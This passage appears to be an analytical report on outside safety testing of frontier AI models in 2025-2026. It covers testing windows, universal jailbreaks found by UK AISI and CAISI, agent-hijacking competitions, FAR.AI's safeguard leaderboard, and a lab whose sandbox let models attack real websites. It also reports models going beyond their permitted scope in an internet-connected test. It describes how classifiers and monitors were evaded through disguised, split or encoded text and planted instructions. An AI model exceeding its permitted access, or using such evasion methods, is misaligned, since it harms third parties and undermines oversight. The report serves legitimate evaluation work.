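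Testers cannot observe some of what they need to know, so they rely on the company's word for it. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. If the answers had been wrong, the added confidence would have been misplaced, and METR might have had no way to find out.

The tests that revealed most were possible only because the developers cooperated. No outsider could have turned off OpenAI's account bans or read its monitors' reasoning without the company's help, and OpenAI did engineering work just for UK AISI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI's greater openness made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. "They should get a bunch of credit for sharing sensitive information with us," she said, as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. A company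 that expects every disclosure to bring bad publicity might go back to giving testers only the public product.

Developers also have good reasons to withhold some things. A helpful-only model will assist anyone who gets hold of it, and a record of a classifier's blind spots would help people evade it. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues accept that this kind of access carries security risks, but argue that companies can reduce them with measures common in other industries, such as expiring accounts, logs of each tester's activity, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive documents.

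Testers got their access because companies cooperated, but a cooperative company can still withhold the one item that would have changed the result. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing what they granted in 2025, which lets readers judge the tests far better than a statement that testing took place. Neither published what the institutes asked for and did not get. That list would help outsiders start to judge whether the limits of a test came from the testers' priorities or the company's.

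### Months of work and days before a launch

UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack the new version. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration in response to what the testers had just found. Anthropic had daily contact with the government testers at critical times. Both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that long collaborations uncover more than single evaluations.

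Repeat testing lets the people who found a weakness check whether the repair works, but it can also make later results harder to interpret. OpenAI improved its monitors by measuring them against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, so by August the safeguards were adapted to one team's way of attacking. That team's growing difficulty may partly reflect this adaptation, which would make it weaker evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against other attackers. A new team could help show how much of the difficulty came from adaptation and how much from generally stronger safeguards.

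Most documented testing periods are much shorter. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, according to Charnock and colleagues, and UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations.

OpenAI faced complaints in April 2025 about how little time it allowed for safety testing. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) drew on eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under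 pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester from the report: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests.

Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so a drop from months to days does not prove the work got worse. But METR's experience with o3 and the smaller o4-mini supports the complaints. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing its evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time". METR had used only simple software to let the models act on their own, and expected that more effort would get better performance out of them, so its results probably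 understated what the models could do.

Preparation takes about as long in a short testing window as in a long one, so a short window leaves disproportionately little time for attacks. If a team needs three days to connect its tools and get them working, a five-day window leaves two days for attacks and a 20-day window leaves 17. Charnock and colleagues write that teams with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong, and often find only the obvious weaknesses.

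Testing time matters most when the testers find nothing. If one person attacks for two eight-hour days without success, the simplified formula for a failed search lets them rule out only rates higher than about one jailbreak every five hours, at 95 percent confidence. After 17 eight-hour days without success, they can rule out rates higher than about one every 45 hours.

Readers can make this calculation only if they know how long the testers worked, and often they don't. METR lists what OpenAI provided for the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails and a technical guide, but doesn't say how long the testers had. Earlier that year, a commentator on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that outside testers "are given only days". The same commentator put the time between Anthropic's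 releases at a month or two. At that pace, a full 20-business-day test would take up much or most of the time between releases.

Work inside a company can also be short. Charnock and colleagues describe two such visits in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found a flaw that METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to notice. The investigation at OpenAI lasted six days on site and involved so much material that the team had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though the agents were often unreliable.

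### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so early testers may work on a checkpoint that is never released. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice in the Financial Times report. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

That may well be true of a particular checkpoint, but a shared name doesn't guarantee it. The Decoder reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview version it had tested earlier. In this case, the early test made the product look more capable than it was, though it did not directly measure safeguards.

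A developer can change its safeguards without changing the model. If customers complain about too many refusals, for example, it might raise a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The request that scored 0.62 in the earlier example, which was blocked during testing, would now get through. The system card could still describe the same model and classifier, and its account of the test would still be accurate.

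A test that finds a flaw also leaves a gap, because the developer fixes the flaw and releases a version the testers have not checked. After UK AISI reported its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which had taken six hours to develop, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the issue was in the deployed version.

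The published result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had already replaced, so it would be unfair to quote the six hours as a measure of the final product. But the repair may not have worked, and until someone outside OpenAI tests the final version, the only evidence that it did comes from OpenAI.

Developers can avoid the gap by giving testers the finished version, as OpenAI did with the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model is usually finished close to its launch, so waiting for that version may leave testers very little time. If they start a month earlier, they may spend that month testing a version that later changes, which Charnock and colleagues list among the drawbacks of long testing windows in their January paper.

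Testers can do most of their testing on early versions and save the final days for a second, shorter test. In that test, they rerun every attack that succeeded, along with some variations, on the version about to be released. Most of this can be automated, and it would show whether the repairs hold and whether a late change has reopened an old weakness. It would not reveal new weaknesses that these attacks don't exploit, so testers still need access after the release. Anthropic's government testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, and CAISI attacked the version of ChatGPT Agent that customers were using.

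## What UK and US government testers found about misuse safeguards

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of testing, these jailbreaks reliably produced answers that broke the developers' rules. The answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute does not name these systems or say how many there were, though its research as a whole covered more than 30.

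The safeguards still varied widely in strength. An expert could break some in minutes, while others took most of a working day.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart during 2024 and 2025. For each model, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. The expert found one for the older model in 10 minutes, and it worked 98 percent of the time. Finding one for the newer model took more than seven hours, and that one worked 89 percent of the time. UK AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort, and expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack.

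Part of the gap arises because the expert did different work in each case. In the 10-minute case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the figure excludes the time it took to discover. In the seven-hour case, the expert had to invent a complex new attack. If someone published that attack before the developer fixed the weakness, others could repeat it in less time. The result still suggests that the known attacks had stopped working on the newer model, since an expert would normally try those first.

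Two models are too few to establish a trend, and UK AISI says it does not intend its report to benchmark particular models or developers. Three further comparisons by UK AISI show how uneven the progress was. The times below are how long experts took to develop a strong universal jailbreak.

| What UK AISI compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
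| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

Comparing results within a single model shows how misleading one good result can be. A developer that published only its result for biological misuse could truthfully report that its safeguards had held for five hours, even though someone seeking help with a different crime could get past the same model's safeguards in 10 minutes.

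UK AISI gives several reasons for the differences. Developers build some classifiers to catch only one category of request, leaving their other safeguards to handle the rest. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend. Blocking detailed questions about growing dangerous pathogens inconveniences a small number of scientists, whereas blocking questions about software flaws hinders everyone whose job is to fix them. Coverage had gaps even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

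UK AISI found that the strength of a safeguard depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into building and testing it, and much less on how capable the model was. Differences in effort therefore explain the gap between companies. Companies also choose which products get their most advanced safeguards, so a strong result for one product may not apply to another from the same company.

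### What a successful jailbreak is worth

UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests in these tests may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. For example, a model could answer 98 percent of a set of biological requests correctly, but in language that only a virologist could follow.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attacks that got past the company's classifiers by breaking up or disguising harmful text. Some of them lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics, from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent. The loss varied with the type of attack, which Anthropic takes as a sign that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. UK AISI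 reports that its own universal jailbreaks caused very little loss of ability.

Other results from the institute suggest that accurate answers can help beginners. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in five succeeded with the internet alone, for example, slightly more than half would have succeeded with a model. Writing a protocol is only one step towards a weapon, but the institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. A jailbreak that preserves the model's accuracy is therefore more worrying in biology than the caveat alone would suggest.

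### Open-weight models and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Safeguards are hardest to maintain on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and run the model without the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people already have. UK AISI saw early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is.

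The cost of building a model with a given ability also tends to fall quickly, so developers with weak safeguards or none will later be able to build models with dangerous skills that only the leading companies can produce today. UK AISI concludes that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

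In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When testers sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to divert it from its task. The victim is usually the agent's own user, so protection against hijacking differs from a safeguard against misuse. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login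 details.

CAISI used a common technique, which American developers had probably seen and trained their models to refuse. UK AISI's experts could invent an attack for each model, so a model can easily do well on CAISI's test and badly on UK AISI's. The 8 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the American models would resist a determined attacker. The 94 percent figure is more informative because it shows that an existing method was enough to get past DeepSeek's refusal training. Anyone who downloaded the model could remove that training, so the weakness matters most when people use the model through a website or app.

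Readers have some reason to be cautious about the evaluation because CAISI's mandate includes promoting American industry. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI also chose the technique and the models for comparison. But small scoring choices can't explain a gap of 94 percent to 8 percent.

CAISI's later work on Chinese models has concentrated on capability. It tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. On the cybersecurity benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. CAISI's main finding on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, though still behind the leading American ones. These results bear indirectly on safeguards,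 because an attacker gains something by jailbreaking a closed model as long as open-weight models remain less capable.

### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025

When testers work with a developer, they can find out how a safeguard fails as well as how long it lasts. UK AISI's work on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering parts of the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

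Some of the flaws UK AISI found were configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because the material never reached it. Testers could miss such errors if they examined the classifier separately, so OpenAI considered the tests of the complete product especially useful.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full moderation system became substantially stronger over the months of testing, although the institute could still break it at the end.

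Government testers attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic, they found five kinds of weakness. Text planted in a conversation could make early classifiers misclassify its content. An attacker could disguise a harmful request with codes or altered characters, or split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent separately. The testers built an automated system that gradually refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation so that the standard detection methods missed it.

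Disguises like these work when the model can interpret a disguised request but the classifier protecting it can't. The classifier lets the request through, and the model answers it. The developer can update the classifier to recognise that disguise, but the attacker can then look for another one that only the model can interpret.

Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the encoded jailbreak. It restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. This is probably the most consequential published result of the 2025 collaborations, because every later attacker faced the redesigned safeguards.

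Anthropic later described another design change, this one to counter attacks that split up harmful text or disguised the answers. Its first classifiers had checked the model's inputs and outputs separately. An answer about food flavourings, for example, looks harmless unless it is read alongside a question that uses "food flavouring" as a code word for a chemical. Anthropic therefore replaced them with a classifier that checks both sides of the conversation together, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. The new classifier needed 50 percent more computing power, so the company added a first check that uses less computing power and sends only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. Anthropic does not say whether the government testers' findings led to this design.

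It also doesn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, which makes it hard to judge what CAISI has contributed to testing misuse safeguards.

CAISI's contribution at OpenAI is much clearer, though it concerned a product's security against intruders. In July 2025, its team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The testers thought at first that other protections made these useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking and got past those protections in about half of their attempts. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user was logged in.

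CAISI's team had expertise in both software and AI models, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. Someone who checked only the software might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities, while someone who checked only the model might never have found them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Faults in ordinary software are easier to fix this quickly than weaknesses in how a classifier recognises harmful text, which may require new training or a new design.

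### The developers' own searches

The companies had searched for jailbreaks too, often for much longer than the government testers. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In the 2025 paper that introduced the classifiers, the company's researchers reported more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since written that one of its bounty programmes found one. Both statements can be true if they refer to different rounds of testing or different versions of the classifiers.

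Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against its newer classifiers produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns. Its September 2025 account omits the number of jailbreaks found, so readers can't tell from the hours how well the safeguards held.

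These figures look hard to reconcile with UK AISI's results. If people found a universal jailbreak every seven hours, 1,700 hours of searching would produce about 240, but Anthropic's testers found none. UK AISI did not name the model that took seven hours, so it may not have been Anthropic's. Even if it was, several other differences would make the comparison imperfect.

Both companies kept changing their safeguards, and the government testers often worked on prototypes and early versions. A universal jailbreak against an early classifier doesn't contradict a long search that found none in its replacement. Anthropic's newer classifiers have the same name as those from early 2025, but the company changed the design so much that hours spent attacking one version are weak evidence about the other.

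The government testers' inside information also let them work faster than an ordinary attacker could, so the time they took is a poor guide to how long criminals would need. But a universal jailbreak may still exist even if less well-informed people have searched for a long time without finding one.

An hour of testing can also involve different kinds of work. Anthropic's 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours work out at almost two a minute, which suggests that many were quick or automated. UK AISI spent its seven hours developing one complex attack. Anthropic says that public bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams can find complex weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge.

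The long searches are still useful evidence because they make it less likely that an ordinary customer will stumble on a universal jailbreak, and they can uncover simple mistakes that specialists might overlook. But the government results show that this evidence doesn't establish that a skilled team would fail. The searches can also go out of date as new attacks appear. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

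### Cybersecurity safeguards in 2026

During 2026, the published results shifted from biology to cybersecurity, where safeguards are harder to get right because a company testing its own network for weaknesses needs much the same help as a criminal trying to break in. OpenAI tries to separate the two by restricting the riskiest help to verified defenders.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had two layers of monitoring on top of its refusal training. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity and passed it to a second model, which assessed the response and blocked it if the risk was too high. The universal jailbreak that UK AISI developed in six hours got past these safeguards on every request tested, including multi-step agentic tasks, which gave the monitors more chances to catch an attack.

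OpenAI's own measurements gave little indication of this. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 followed its cybersecurity policy in 92.8 percent of difficult cases from real use and 97.5 percent of artificial ones. Both scores come from fixed sets of requests, which do not adapt as UK AISI's experts did.

The public still has no confirmation that OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 worked, because a configuration issue stopped UK AISI from checking it. The Decoder reported that the issue was in the deployed version, while OpenAI says only that it affected "the version provided". OpenAI also says the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external red-teaming campaigns, but it does not say whether they blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

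For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of attack and repair. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. This partly answers the caveat about compliance, since it is much easier to check whether an exploit runs than whether a biological protocol would produce a weapon.

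By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether attacks became harder to develop as the repairs accumulated. If the rounds all took about as long, the repairs were probably blocking individual attacks without making the next one much harder to find, whereas steadily rising times would mean the safeguards were getting stronger even though they kept failing.

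The results for GPT-5.6 are more striking because OpenAI had searched so extensively itself. It spent the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip used in AI data centres, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. This is like running 1,000 of those chips for about a month. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Share of tasks completed |
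|---|---|
| No jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6 percent |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0 percent |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards in place early in testing | 10.0 percent |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0 percent |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so only the safeguards could keep an attacker from using its full capability. They stopped most of the tasks at first and all of them after the repair. But the result after the repair applies to only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about and its engineers had used to improve the safeguards. UK AISI's experts found other attacks within hours, though they too had inside information, including the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers.

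OpenAI's tests of its monitors also suggest that cybersecurity was the weaker area. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biological cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The biological and cybersecurity examples were different, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. Still, the gap fits UK AISI's earlier finding that biological safeguards were usually the hardest to break.

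UK AISI's results don't show whether safeguards are getting harder to break. One model's non-biological safeguards fell in 10 minutes in the 2025 report, while GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards lasted six hours. But the institute did not name the earlier model or the kind of request, so the difference could come entirely from comparing different companies or different crimes. The GPT-5.6 results don't establish a trend either, because "within hours" could mean two hours or ten.

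OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. It aims to make them hard to find and to detect attackers before they succeed. UK AISI's jailbreaks do not prove that the safeguards failed to meet this aim, because its experts had advantages that a criminal would lack. But OpenAI's argument depends on how much longer a criminal would take to find one, and neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published a figure for GPT-5.6.

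With its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If the improvement is real, it would matter most when a disguised request gets past the classifiers, because the model would be more likely to refuse it.

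However, the comparison may make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests on cybersecurity and other subjects. The prompts came from attack programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those models to do badly. An attack developed against one model often works less well on another, even if the second is no stronger overall. To reduce a related problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data.

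OpenAI also ran tests in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it withheld unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts, which is closer to what a developer faces when a criminal keeps trying. Astra did better than earlier models here too. These attackers differed from the ones in its training, so the result is better evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar methods, though OpenAI still chose both the attackers and the requests.

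## What contracted firms and independent laboratories found, and who pays them

Private testers can try attacks and requests that the developer did not choose. When they work under contract, the public often sees their results only as a passage in the developer's system card. Testers who run public competitions or test finished products through an ordinary paid account can publish the results themselves.

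### A competition to break AI agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, some unreleased, from eight developers. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated settings. In one, the model was a medical clerk with access to patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's file. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks. An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to experts at UK AISI.

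Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on all the behaviours tested. The paper gives a higher overall success rate of 12.7 percent because it divides by sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

Participants succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions when they gave the agent instructions directly and in 27.1 percent when they tried to hijack it through planted instructions. Direct requests for prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, succeeded in 4.8 percent of sessions, which is the most relevant figure for misuse safeguards.

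The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks caused violations in 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts, in close to 100 percent for most models. The organisers chose attacks that had already worked, so these figures apply to someone with a collection of proven attacks, not to a beginner.

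Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one product and use it against another. The competition's organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and warn that this may have inflated its failure rate, presumably because participants had already practised their attacks on other models.

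Gray Swan's later competition covered only hijacking. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2 percent of attempts. This rate is close to the 2025 figure, but the models, tasks and participants were different, so the similarity doesn't show that agents failed to improve.

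### Whether more capable models are harder to break

More capable models were slightly harder to attack. The organisers compared how often the selected attacks succeeded against each model with its score on GPQA, the science test, and the UK AI Security Institute reports an R² of 0.097. This means that, in a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in attack success rates. With only about 20 models, a link this weak could easily arise by chance.

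Individual models show the same pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionately harder to attack. These results are consistent with UK AISI's view that developers' effort matters more than capability. However, the competition didn't measure effort, so its results can only make capability a less likely explanation.

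More recent models also differ more in security than in performance. F5, which sells security products, publishes rankings of models on both through its research arm. In F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38 and 53 percent, while their security scores ranged from 16.25 for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

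FAR.AI published a ranking of four leading models' safeguards on 29 July 2026. It drew on 67 attack techniques, which could be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and developed a few itself. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

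FAR.AI ran all 1,500 attacks against each model in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber-attacks. It had 72 harmful requests for each domain. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight of them. If an attack succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 different requests. If it again succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on the full set and applied its three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

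| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

About 6 percent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's, although the expert had not tailored those attacks to any model. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent. A spending figure would need to be cut to a third to allow for an unlucky search, but the lower bound already allows for one.

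FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. None of the expert-designed attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, whereas ten were on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 was no better protected than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. UK AISI had also usually found biological safeguards to be the strongest.

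The scoring may also have missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the automated scorers had missed 23.6 percent of real successes and counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80 percent of requests would score about 62 percent and fall short of the threshold. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate.

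### Why the test is only a minimum

FAR.AI bases its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on attacks that are easy to obtain and that some developers already defend against, so a company whose model fails can't argue that nobody knew how to stop these attacks. FAR.AI adapted the techniques instead of copying prompts word for word because developers tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. The standard leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because running them for every combination would cost too much.

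Passing a safety test proves much less than failing one. If a tester tries 1,000 randomly chosen attacks and none succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of all possible attacks that would succeed is about 0.3 percent. If there are 100 million possible attacks, about 300,000 could still succeed.

UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.6 and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found none in either model. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had repaired its safeguards before FAR.AI's tests. But UK AISI's experts could invent attacks, adapt them and use inside information about the safeguards, and FAR.AI's method includes none of these.

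F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) provides some independent support for the ranking. Claude Fable 5 entered the company's leaderboard at the top for security, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. This makes it less likely that FAR.AI's choice of attacks produced the gap, though both organisations may have used similar public techniques.

FAR.AI had tested another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts in every domain tested. CAISI had reached a similar result with an earlier DeepSeek model. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

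Another series of FAR.AI tests shows that a good result may not carry over to the next model. The tests measured whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked without a jailbreak. FAR.AI reported its first results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes large improvements in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of more than 50 percentage points. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini had become worse with Gemini 3 Pro.

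### Irregular's testing error

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 45 employees, tests models' hacking abilities before release. It typically tells a model to attack a simulated target, scores the attempt and recommends safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* The simulation is often cut off from the internet so that the model can't reach real systems.

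In several of Irregular's tests, the models could in fact reach the internet. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also attacked outside systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

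Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and called the fix "very straightforward". If he is right, a routine check of the connection before each test might have prevented the attacks.

The mistake also casts doubt on the affected results. A model with internet access can look up tools and techniques it was supposed to do without, so it may have seemed more capable than it would have been in isolation. Four developers used the same firm, so one faulty set-up affected them all. Hiring several testers gives less protection against such errors if the testers share an environment or a method.

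Customers and the public couldn't judge how widespread the problem was. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected clients other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular had told four companies in late July. The fourth, Google, disclosed its incident only in September. Confidentiality terms may explain the silence.

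Government testers have made mistakes too. Unlike Irregular, UK AISI knew its test was connected to the internet. It had deliberately given models access for the test, which began on 25 July, but had not explicitly told them how they could use it. It later identified 19 cases in which models went beyond the permitted scope. UK AISI detected the activity through its security monitoring on 28 July and, by OpenAI's account, contained it within about an hour.

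### How payment could bias a tester

A developer can influence the result by choosing who does the test, as well as by limiting what testers see. Suppose two honest firms test similar products, and one finds universal jailbreaks in nine of ten products while the other finds them in three of ten. A developer that hires the second firm will usually get a clean report. It may choose that firm for good reasons, such as price or speed.

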